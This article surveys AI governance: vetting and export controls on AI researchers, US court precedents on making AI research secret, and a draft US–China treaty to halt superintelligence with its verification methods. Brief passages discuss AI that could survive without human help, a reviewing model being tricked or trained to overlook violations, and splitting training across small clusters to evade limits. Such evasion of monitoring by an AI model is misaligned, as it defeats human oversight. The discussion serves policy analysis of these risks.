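The article recommends that AI companies adopt technology control plans, which are written rules on who may see controlled information and under what conditions. Other industries record who opens which files, and an AI company would also record employees' prompts to its models and the responses. These logs would discourage misuse, help investigators find violations and give the company evidence if it had to report one to the government.

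The article also recommends matching the background checks to the harm an employee could do:

| Employee's access | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| No access to sensitive models or information | Check the person's immigration status and search government lists of restricted people |
| Unreleased models, or tests of weapons and hacking abilities | Also review travel, contacts and business ties with countries of concern |
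| Ability to copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards | Also examine foreign influence and personal finances, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks |

Some foreign employees would still need a licence. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials examine for signs that the person might pass the technology on. The company must keep the employee away from the controlled work until officials decide. Nationals of some partner countries can see certain technologies without a licence, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exemption.

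The separate rules on military technology are stricter because the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A company can't always predict whether a model's answer will fall under the military rules or the ordinary ones. Just Security therefore expects companies to keep some employees out of tests designed to produce weapons information, but let them use the models for other work.

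Privacy law is another obstacle. In California, an employer that orders certain background reports from an outside firm must tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written consent and offer a copy. But a specialist in economic espionage told the Senate that companies should not share a counterintelligence assessment with a job candidate. The article suggests that the government keep the sensitive details and give the company only a recommendation about access. An employee could then lose a job without seeing the evidence, much like a Chinese traveller who receives no reasons for an exit ban.

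### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. BIS lifted the requirement on 30 June after negotiations.

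The order went well beyond the usual deemed-export rule by controlling access to the models themselves, whether or not they revealed anything secret. It lasted only 18 days, but BIS could issue a similar order for another model. According to The Information, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models altogether, until the industry objected.

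A lasting order of that kind would seriously harm American companies. In July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a CSET estimate that Just Security cites.

### What controls on people do to the work

These controls show that a government can identify key AI specialists and restrict them. Researchers need employers, passports and access to models, and officials can act through each of these.

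But China's travel controls keep researchers in Chinese laboratories. An engineer who can't accept a job in California may instead make DeepSeek's models more capable. The American controls are similarly limited, since a US citizen needs no licence for the same access as a Chinese colleague, however reckless the project. They could also make safety work harder, because tests for dangerous abilities are among the tasks most likely to exclude skilled foreign staff. The proposed logs and checks would do more for safety if companies applied them to every employee with sensitive access.

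Controls on people are also an imperfect way to keep secrets, because a researcher barred from traveling abroad can still make a video call or publish a paper. A travel ban is better at keeping skills that are hard to write down, along with whatever the researcher invents next, within the country.

China's controls could make recruitment much harder and push more engineers to emigrate. Bloomberg notes that ambitious Chinese engineers may decide to leave earlier in their careers. Engineers can still go before they become important enough to restrict, so the policy penalises those who stay and succeed. Just Security cites a figure from MacroPolo, a research group, that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. The Chinese controls are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on emigration.

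Foreign companies may also become reluctant to depend on Chinese specialists. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expects limits on skilled workers to do more damage than China's limits on moving money. "You cannot easily replace a process engineer who cannot board a plane," she said, as quoted in Prior's *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (2026). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that democracies should keep researchers through better funding and careful security rules instead of copying China.

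That advice suits a country competing for talent. If a country banned dangerous research, good pay wouldn't keep researchers who wanted to do the banned work. Some would move to a country that allowed it, and the government might be tempted to stop them from leaving. It would have less reason to do so if the other countries with large AI industries adopted the same ban.

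## What US courts would allow: the encryption cases and proposals to make AI research secret

If the US government ordered a researcher to keep an AI discovery secret, the researcher could challenge the order in court. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and judges are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before publication. No American court appears to have ruled on such a ban for AI research. The closest precedents are a case about an encryption program, which the government lost, and one about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, which it won.

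### Bernstein's encryption program

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. Export law at the time treated encryption software as a munition but did not restrict hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a code of fixed length. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, because a programmer could easily build encryption from a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle partly to show how. He described it in a mathematical paper, in fewer than four printed pages of source code, and in English instructions that followed the code step by step.

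Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish three items, including a paper, and it replied that he needed one for each. After he sued, the department dropped the requirement for the paper. In December 1996 the federal district court for the Northern District of California held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton had just moved the licensing of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which wrote similar rules. The same judge struck those down in August 1997.

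Under the Commerce rules, posting encryption code on the internet usually counted as an export. Bernstein could print his code in a book without a licence, but he needed one to send the same text abroad on a floppy disk. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant who was refused could not appeal to a court.

The government appealed, arguing that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges disagreed. They reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers express ideas in it much as economists do in graphs. In their view, the code's practical use didn't remove its protection. They rejected the licensing system because officials had unlimited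 discretion and no firm deadline, and no judge could review their decisions. The third judge saw the rules as a limit on conduct because he thought most people who export encryption code want to use it and couldn't read it if they tried.

The victory lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Before the rehearing, the government changed its rules to allow exemptions for publicly available encryption code, and the court canceled the rehearing because there was nothing left to decide. Judges can still borrow the opinion's reasoning, but they don't have to follow it.

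### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article in which Howard Morland, a freelance writer, explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials replied that it contained restricted data, the "born secret" category of nuclear information, and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued.

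Judge Robert Warren sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), heard in the Western District of Wisconsin. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement with Morland's help, but he thought the article might let a medium-sized country build one sooner. Morland said his information was already public, but Warren found that some of the key concepts were not, relying partly on a statement from the physicist Hans Bethe. He based his decision on a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage freedom of the press, which a later court could repair, but wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war.

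Warren also had to address the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in that case that the government must prove publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Warren held that Morland's article met this test. That was a generous reading of "immediate", since a country that had the article would still have needed a large industry and many skilled scientists to build a hydrogen bomb.

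His order never reached the Supreme Court. Although the government had won in court, it abandoned the case after other newspapers published the secret, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

### Which parts of an AI system are speech

Mark and Scher applied these cases to AI in September 2025. They expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that train and run a model, because engineers write them, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. They don't expect it to protect the weights, because people don't discuss a trillion numbers individually, and the numbers are instructions for a machine rather than a person.

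Their argument about weights relies partly on comparing them to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, which they mistakenly say the judges in *Bernstein* refused to protect. The Ninth Circuit stated in a footnote that it had no opinion on object code, because Snuffle didn't include any. In 2001, another appeals court ruling on a program that unlocked DVDs presumed that the First Amendment covers both source code and object code when programmers exchange them. It still upheld the law against the program, because the law was aimed at what the program did.

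A newer ruling gives Mark and Scher better support. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on 3D printers. New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents who aren't licensed or registered gun manufacturers, and the company sued. In February 2026 the Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code. The judges compared such code to pilots' navigation charts, which contain information but serve as tools. Courts must look at what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code conveys, if anything. The company lost because its complaint didn't explain these things.

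Under this test, the same weights could be speech in one setting and not in another. A company that publishes a model for customers to run is supplying a tool, while a university group that publishes a small model so colleagues can study how it works has a better claim to be communicating. *Defense Distributed* could therefore help some developers. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protection, if judges find their code expressive enough.

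The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, but it may soon do so. Defense Distributed asked the Court in August 2026 to hear its New Jersey 3D-printing case (Josh C, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*). The Court told New Jersey to respond the following month (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

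A developer could also argue that the First Amendment protects what its model writes. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model as that person's own speech, and the First Amendment also protects the right to receive speech. On that view, a ban on releasing a model restricts its users' rights as well as the developer's. Courts haven't settled this either. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

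### Bans and licences

How much the government must prove depends on the kind of restraint. A classic prior restraint forbids someone to publish particular information, as Warren's order did. Courts presume such a restraint is unconstitutional, so the government has to meet something like Stewart's test to justify it. Mark and Scher think a law that made AI research secret would lead to restraints of this kind. Labeling research secret would not be enough by itself, because the government would have to enforce the label against someone who wanted to publish.

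An administrative prior restraint makes people get permission first, as when a city requires a permit for a parade. Courts tolerate this more readily if the law has four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission;
- a prompt decision;
- the right to go to a judge;
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal.

The encryption rules had no clear standards, reliable deadline or access to a judge. Mark and Scher think a licence for releasing AI models could survive a court challenge if Congress included all four safeguards.

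Safeguards may not be enough if officials refuse a licence because of a model's output, such as instructions for a biological weapon. The government would then probably have to show that the rule serves a compelling purpose and restricts little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think it could. Their main precedent is a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two terrorist groups. The government did not have to show that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect the danger of biological weapons to persuade judges more easily than the danger of losing control of AI, which some courts may find too abstract.

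Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI development, so he has little reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

### A researcher with a better training method

Suppose a university researcher finds a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computation. She wants to publish a paper, the training code and the weights of a small demonstration model. Congress has passed a law that makes such methods secret, and the government asks a judge to stop her.

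The paper has the strongest protection because it is ordinary scientific writing. The code is probably protected too, since other researchers will read it to learn the method. The weights are the easiest part to suppress, but suppressing them would achieve very little, because anyone with the paper could train their own model.

The government's legal case would be strongest if it involved hardware that nobody can monitor. Suppose a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train with known methods. At the speed assumed earlier, a single server with eight H100s would need about four years to train it with known methods and less than five months with the new method.

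The harm would be irreparable once the method was public. It would be harder to call it direct, since someone else would have to read the paper, train the model and decide to misuse it. On a strict reading, it would not be immediate either if the training alone took months. Warren accepted a chain of events at least as long, but he had detailed statements from weapons experts, and nobody disputed the bomb's effects. Mark and Scher think a court would want equally hard evidence about AI. Officials would have a reasonable chance if they could show that an existing model of that size had already helped amateurs in tests. They would probably lose if they could only argue that faster progress makes it more likely that someone loses control of a future system.

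The judge would also ask whether a narrower order would be enough. Warren blocked only the technical parts of Morland's article and thought the magazine could make its political case without them. A training method may fit in a few lines, so blocking only those lines could amount to blocking the whole paper. The order would also become pointless as soon as another team published the same idea, which could easily happen because many groups work on the same problems.

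The government could instead require researchers to apply for permission, with a deadline of perhaps two weeks and a right to go to court. That would correct the worst faults of the encryption rules. Mark and Scher defend licences for releasing models, but a licence for scientific papers would be harder to defend. The Ninth Circuit wrote that attempts to stop the flow of scientific ideas "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment".

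Even under a lawful secrecy order, the researcher could still use her method, and so could a company that found it first. Frontier developers already keep many of their methods secret, so a ban on publication would mostly affect universities and developers that share their work. To stop dangerous research, a government would have to forbid the experiments themselves. Such a ban should be easier to defend than a ban on publication, because running a training job looks more like conduct than writing a paper does. However, Mark and Scher warn that courts could still treat an outright moratorium as a classic prior restraint if they decide that developing AI is protected speech.

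### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can already order private inventors to keep their inventions secret, even if it neither funded nor owns them. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and issues a secrecy order. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it for as long as the agency thinks necessary. Inventors can claim compensation if they comply, but breaking an order can lead to the loss of patent rights and up to two years in prison. Several thousand orders are in force. Mark and Scher trace the idea to a 1917 law.

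In principle, an order could cover a training method or a chip design, but the Act applies only to people who apply for a patent. It doesn't cover a company that keeps its method as a trade secret, or a researcher who posts a paper without applying for one. Google holds a patent on the Transformer, for example, but its researchers published the design in 2017, about two years before the patent office granted the patent.

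Congress could extend the Act to unpatented AI research, but the Act would then lose its best legal defence, which is that inventors who apply for patents have chosen to ask the government for a benefit and can expect conditions in return.

### What Congress would have to write

A president probably couldn't create a general secrecy or licensing system without Congress. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of its own powers. Mark and Scher found no agency with the authority to license frontier models or make AI research secret. President Biden's 2023 AI order relied on the Defense Production Act, which is meant to secure supplies for national defence and is a poor basis for restricting what companies release.

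Export law may give the government more power than their analysis suggests. BIS's brief order to Anthropic in June 2026 is an example, but the dispute ended in negotiations and set no legal precedent. The exemption for published information limits this power.

Even with authority from Congress, a new agency could be too slow. Before a major rule takes effect, the White House budget office may review the draft for up to 90 days, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office may then take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to between a third and a tenth of its previous level each year, a compute threshold chosen at the start of those eight months would be two to four and a half times too high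 by the end.

An agency that wants to send the same questions to ten or more companies needs separate approval for its forms. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268, because their total leaves out the final review. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these procedures. Exemptions already exist for emergencies and for military and foreign affairs. In 2004 an appeals court upheld a pilot-licensing rule that the government had issued without public comment more than a year after the attacks of September 11. But judges don't always allow this, and one struck down the national Covid-19 mask rule for travellers partly because the government had skipped public comment.

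Due process is a smaller obstacle. The Constitution requires fair procedures before the government takes away something a person is entitled to, including a licence. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had to hold a hearing on whether an uninsured driver might have been at fault in an accident before suspending the driver's licence. An AI company could expect a hearing too, unless the danger was too urgent to wait for one, as it can be when officials seize spoiled food. Mark and Scher suggest licences that expire, so that a company can't claim a permanent right to one.

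A secrecy law would also have to define what it covers. New Jersey's law survived a vagueness challenge because it names particular kinds of digital file and one function, programming a 3D printer to make a gun. A definition such as "methods that reduce the compute needed to train a language model" is much broader and would cover a good deal of ordinary computer science.

### Searches of chips and data centres

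Controls on hardware avoid most of these First Amendment problems, and Mark and Scher place them outside the First Amendment entirely. In *Bernstein* the Ninth Circuit contrasted the encryption rules with building permits. A city could misuse a permit law against a newspaper that wants a new printing plant, but the law is too blunt to be very useful for censorship. A limit on large computing clusters is similar, as long as it treats all owners alike. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers. A chip rule that singled out developers for their political views should also be struck down.

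Monitoring how people use their chips raises questions under the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Since 1978 workplace safety inspectors have needed a warrant when an owner refuses to let them in, though this warrant is easier to get than a police warrant. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because owners had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. A cloud company's customer records are similar to a guest register. The government could probably make the company keep them, but it should expect to have to offer the company a hearing before demanding to see them.

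Courts allow inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and gun dealing. They might add frontier data centres if Congress created a strict licensing system, but in 2015 the Supreme Court counted only four such trades and seemed reluctant to add more.

Monitoring built into the chip would go further, because the government would be making a company change its product. Bernabei and colleagues recall that in 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple help it get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, and the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could decide. Whether the government can force a company to make such a change is still unsettled, but a modern statute such as the Chip Security Act would give it a stronger legal case than the FBI had under a general law from 1789.

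Property rights could make monitoring expensive. Bernabei and colleagues suggest that a chip might record snapshots of a model's weights, so that inspectors could check what the chip's owner was training. Those weights may have cost a billion dollars to produce. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it reveals secrets it had promised to protect. A meter that reported only how many operations the chip performed would avoid most of the risk of revealing such secrets.

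### Europe and human rights law

European courts would probably let a government restrict publication more than American courts would. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but permits national security restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society. Judges weigh the harm against the restriction in each case. They examine prior restraints very closely, but don't start with the heavy presumption against them that American courts apply. The main United Nations treaty on civil rights has a similar test. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights also specifically protects scientific research, which would help a researcher challenging an EU rule.

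In the 1980s the British government obtained court orders barring newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a memoir by a former intelligence officer. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1991 that the orders were justified only until July 1987, when an American publisher released the book and the information was no longer secret.

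## A draft treaty that limits both chips and research

A research ban that survived in American courts would still apply only in the United States. Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that if the United States halted frontier development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty for the United States and China to lead and other countries to join. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, relied mainly on limiting computing power, but the MIRI draft also restricts research.

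The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the problem of controlling such systems. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would govern by consensus. A technical body under it would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. The drafters concede that the political will for this does not exist yet.

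### Limits on training and on chips

The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who would see the code and data and allow only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

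These limits are strict. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as the ban allows, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that level. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods keep making it possible to train more capable models with the same amount of computation.

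The limit on hardware follows from the limits on training. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip runs at half its top speed for 8-bit numbers, or about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

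10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63.2 million seconds, or two years

So in about a week, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could secretly pass the level that requires approval, but reaching the level the treaty bans would take two years. To stop people from splitting a large cluster into small ones, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same building or joined by connections faster than an ordinary internet line.

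Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Every transfer would need approval and two weeks' notice. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had confirmed its destruction.

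Enforcement gets harder as clusters get smaller. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. The limit of 16 is therefore far below what inspectors could reliably detect. The American rule of November 2026 sets its computing power threshold for restricting service to Chinese customers about 47 times higher.

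### What researchers would have to stop

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- ways to spread a training run over many unmonitored sites, or otherwise get around the limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The treaty's Research Controls division would classify this work as either controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and gave the division access. Prohibited research would have to stop, and nobody could fund, host, teach or publish it. The ban covers so many kinds of support because a project can cross borders, for example when a company in one country employs someone in another who operates chips in a third. The draft doesn't say which research belongs in each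 class, and the division could move the boundary later.

Research on particular applications would remain unrestricted if it did not make AI more capable in general. Applications listed in the draft are medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

Under Article IX, a national agency in each country would enforce these rules. The agency would explain to researchers in neighbouring fields which research is forbidden, and run a secure channel for anyone who made a forbidden discovery by accident. It would impose penalties, which the draft describes only as proportionate and severe enough to deter. A footnote suggests that governments might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity, which assumes a great deal about individual researchers' moral responsibility.

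American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or now do similar work, with someone from the researcher's own government watching for misconduct. They could also track where these people work. If a dozen specialists in training language models left their jobs in the same month for an obscure institute, officials would have reason to ask what the institute was doing.

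### How many people the rules would cover

The work of monitoring depends on where officials draw the line:

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

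Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 people credited on six leading models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They raised this to 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little to be counted this way. The estimate is rough, and the true number has probably grown since.

Still, 5,000 is a manageable number. A hundred officials, each doing two interviews a week, could interview everyone twice a year. Covering everyone who attends the conferences would take 1,400 interviewers, which is expensive but possible. Nobody could interview tens of millions of people, so this part of the treaty works only while advanced AI research remains a rare skill.

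### How inspectors could check

In June 2026 Scher listed 28 ways to check that banned research had stopped. Eight are for finding secret projects. Twelve apply to organisations that governments already know could do the research, such as OpenAI. Five monitor what declared chips compute, and three aim to stop dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. Scher says five of the 28, such as speeches by national leaders about the importance of compliance, are not really verification.

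He ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented an informant from reporting and offer asylum to the informant's family. It does not include payments, because governments might see them as bribes to betray the country. Whistleblowing costs little and threatens nobody's privacy, but it requires someone inside the project to object, and five committed people are more likely to keep a secret than five hundred.

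Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question a facility's staff. Interviewers would ask whether someone had done forbidden research since the ban began. The observer from the researcher's home country is supposed to protect the researcher, but an observer from an authoritarian government could also frighten them into silence. Scher would also fund research on lie detection, though he admits that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

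Known AI companies could have resident auditors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But few people outside the AI companies could recognise an important new training method, so governments would have to hire auditors from the same small group they were trying to watch.

AI could do some of this reading. A company would submit its code and experiment records to a model that reported only violations, such as a new training algorithm, and kept everything else private. Inspectors would have to make sure the company submitted all its code, and that nobody had tricked the reviewing model or trained it to overlook violations.

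Inspectors could also look for the results of secret research. A hidden laboratory might find a better training method using a few dozen chips, but it would need a large cluster to benefit fully, and most large clusters would be in monitored sites. If inspectors there read the code for every substantial training run, they could notice a method that nobody had published or approved. This can work even when the research stays hidden, but it fails if the laboratory also has a large secret data centre.

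### What criminal penalties would achieve

Scher expects the law alone to deter much frontier AI research. Most people and companies avoid serious crimes, and investors would leave a field where they could face prison. He guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

Of 5,000 people, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500. They would have lost their employers' chips and most of their colleagues, so their progress would probably slow by more than the drop in headcount. But the estimate makes most sense for people defying their own government. Researchers in a secret government programme would have little to fear from the national police.

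Scher worries most about secret data centres. A hidden project could use one to test ideas and run AI systems that do the research, which would make interviews and employment records much less useful.

The draft lets people keep running existing models because Scher and colleagues thought those models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. In the TasteVal tests a year later, Claude Opus 5.5 chose small experiments more efficiently than human experts did. A treaty signed now would probably have to require monitoring of how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. The drafters had warned that monitoring use would be more intrusive and might be impossible.

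### Why each half needs the other

Barnett, one of the draft's four authors, argued in August 2026 that a limit on training would fail if research continued. At the speeds used above, 16 H100s would need about a thousand years to repeat Grok 4's training, but three tenfold improvements in methods would cut that to one year.

A research ban alone would also fail, because developers could build much larger models with known methods. Without monitored chips, inspectors would also lose their best chance of noticing new methods in use. Some research threatens the chip limits directly. If developers learned to train one model across hundreds of small clusters, they could carry out an illegal training run using clusters that were each legal. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would create.

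He lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to undo:

| Reversibility | Ways to lose control |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners defeat the chip monitors; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; threats of enforcement lack credibility |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of chip production; training across small clusters becomes practical; research bans fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics becomes less favourable |
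| Almost impossible to reverse | Training methods keep improving; a new approach needs far less computation; someone creates a catastrophically dangerous model, releases it, or releases one that can survive without human help |

These are one advocate's judgements, but the reasoning behind the last row is convincing. For example, training a dangerous model leaves copies of its weights on many chips and in many saved versions, so even an honest developer could not prove it had deleted them all.

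Running the model would also be easy to hide. The treaty would let people own 16 H100s without monitoring, and their 1.28 terabytes of fast memory would be enough to run a model as large as the leading published ones. Barnett therefore wants governments to stop dangerous models from being trained rather than try to control their use afterwards. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous even if its only danger is that it could help someone build a more dangerous one.

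Nobody can predict when one of these losses will become permanent, so Barnett recommends cheap preparations now, such as tracking chips and keeping chip-making in few countries. These would keep a halt possible without starting one.

### Koonin's case that nobody can verify it

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary of energy for science, argued against the whole approach in *Regulating AI Development* (June 2026). He points out that nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and visit enrichment plants, whereas AI training produces no distinctive radiation or tremor, its methods are public, and its products are files that anyone can copy. He writes that training a model with 70 billion weights on a rented cluster is indistinguishable from running a weather forecast, and that a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account".

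Training a model of that size on, for example, 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, the run would take 1,000 H100s 73 days and cost about $3.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and the cloud company would have a record of it. Koonin is right that an outside observer couldn't tell the run from a weather forecast, but the treaty would put inspectors inside the building, where they could see the code and rerun part of the declared work to check that the results matched.

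His argument is much stronger against the ban on research, because experiments on eight chips leave almost no trace and new ideas leave none. Scher himself is unsure how easily governments could verify such a ban, and acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

One weakness of the draft itself is that China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection at 24 hours' notice, but the Executive Council would have to agree by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state no right to refuse such an inspection, though no country has ever requested one. A blocked request would at least alert the other government, and the draft encourages both governments to keep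 spying on each other.

### States that refuse or cheat

Koonin also doubts that states would keep their promises. He compares AI with greenhouse gases, where governments signed a series of agreements and then missed their targets or withdrew when the costs became clear. He expects more cheating over AI because it brings military power as well as wealth. Closed societies could pretend to comply with a treaty that open societies were visibly following.

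Scher and colleagues answer that a leader who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would have no reason to cheat. The treaty would put pressure on leaders who did not believe this. Countries outside it could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. A country that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or bomb the data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

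Those threats might work on a small country, though North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. They are barely credible between two nuclear powers. So the treaty depends on American and Chinese leaders both fearing superintelligence more than they fear each other. Much of Koonin's objection would lose its force if they did, but better inspection methods would not save the agreement without that shared fear.

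### Lost benefits, vague rules and surveillance

A halt would also give up the benefits of better AI. Koonin mentions drug development, cancer diagnosis and crop yields, and expects doctors, farmers and software developers to fight any long restriction. The treaty would partly meet this objection by leaving today's models running and allowing specialised medical research, but it would still forbid the more capable general-purpose models that might have helped doctors. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify it.

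Researchers would struggle to know what is legal. The draft forbids methods that would "significantly" raise capability or "dramatically" reduce computation, and its authors admit that their definition of AI may be too broad. Suppose a hospital's engineers find a faster way to train a model that reads X-rays. Their purpose is exempt, but the same method might also make language models cheaper to train. They could ask the Research Controls division for a ruling, but by then they might already have told colleagues about the idea. The ban on teaching and publishing would also face a serious constitutional challenge in the United States.

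Scher treats surveillance as a major risk. He warns that officials could misuse some of his methods to persecute political opponents or suppress legitimate science. China already decides which AI specialists may travel, and a treaty requiring every government to keep lists of researchers would give such controls international approval.

The drafters reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They propose narrow powers and more transparency to limit abuse. Their comparison will persuade only people who think superintelligence is reasonably close, because anyone else will see a treaty that is sure to bring surveillance but protects against only a distant possibility.

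### Other bargains between the United States and China

Some proposals would put less pressure on researchers. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) considered a worldwide moratorium on making AI chips. Rival states could easily check compliance by watching a few dozen factories, and limits on research would be helpful but perhaps unnecessary. They thought the moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades if the world had not yet built enough chips to create it. That condition becomes less likely to hold as more data centres are built.

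They compared the draft treaty with three published plans. *A Narrow Path* proposes a treaty to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, with licences for large training runs. *Keep the Future Human* would enforce limits through the chips themselves and make developers of the riskiest systems more liable for harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on powers threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. This avoids the need for a treaty but could start a conflict by mistake.

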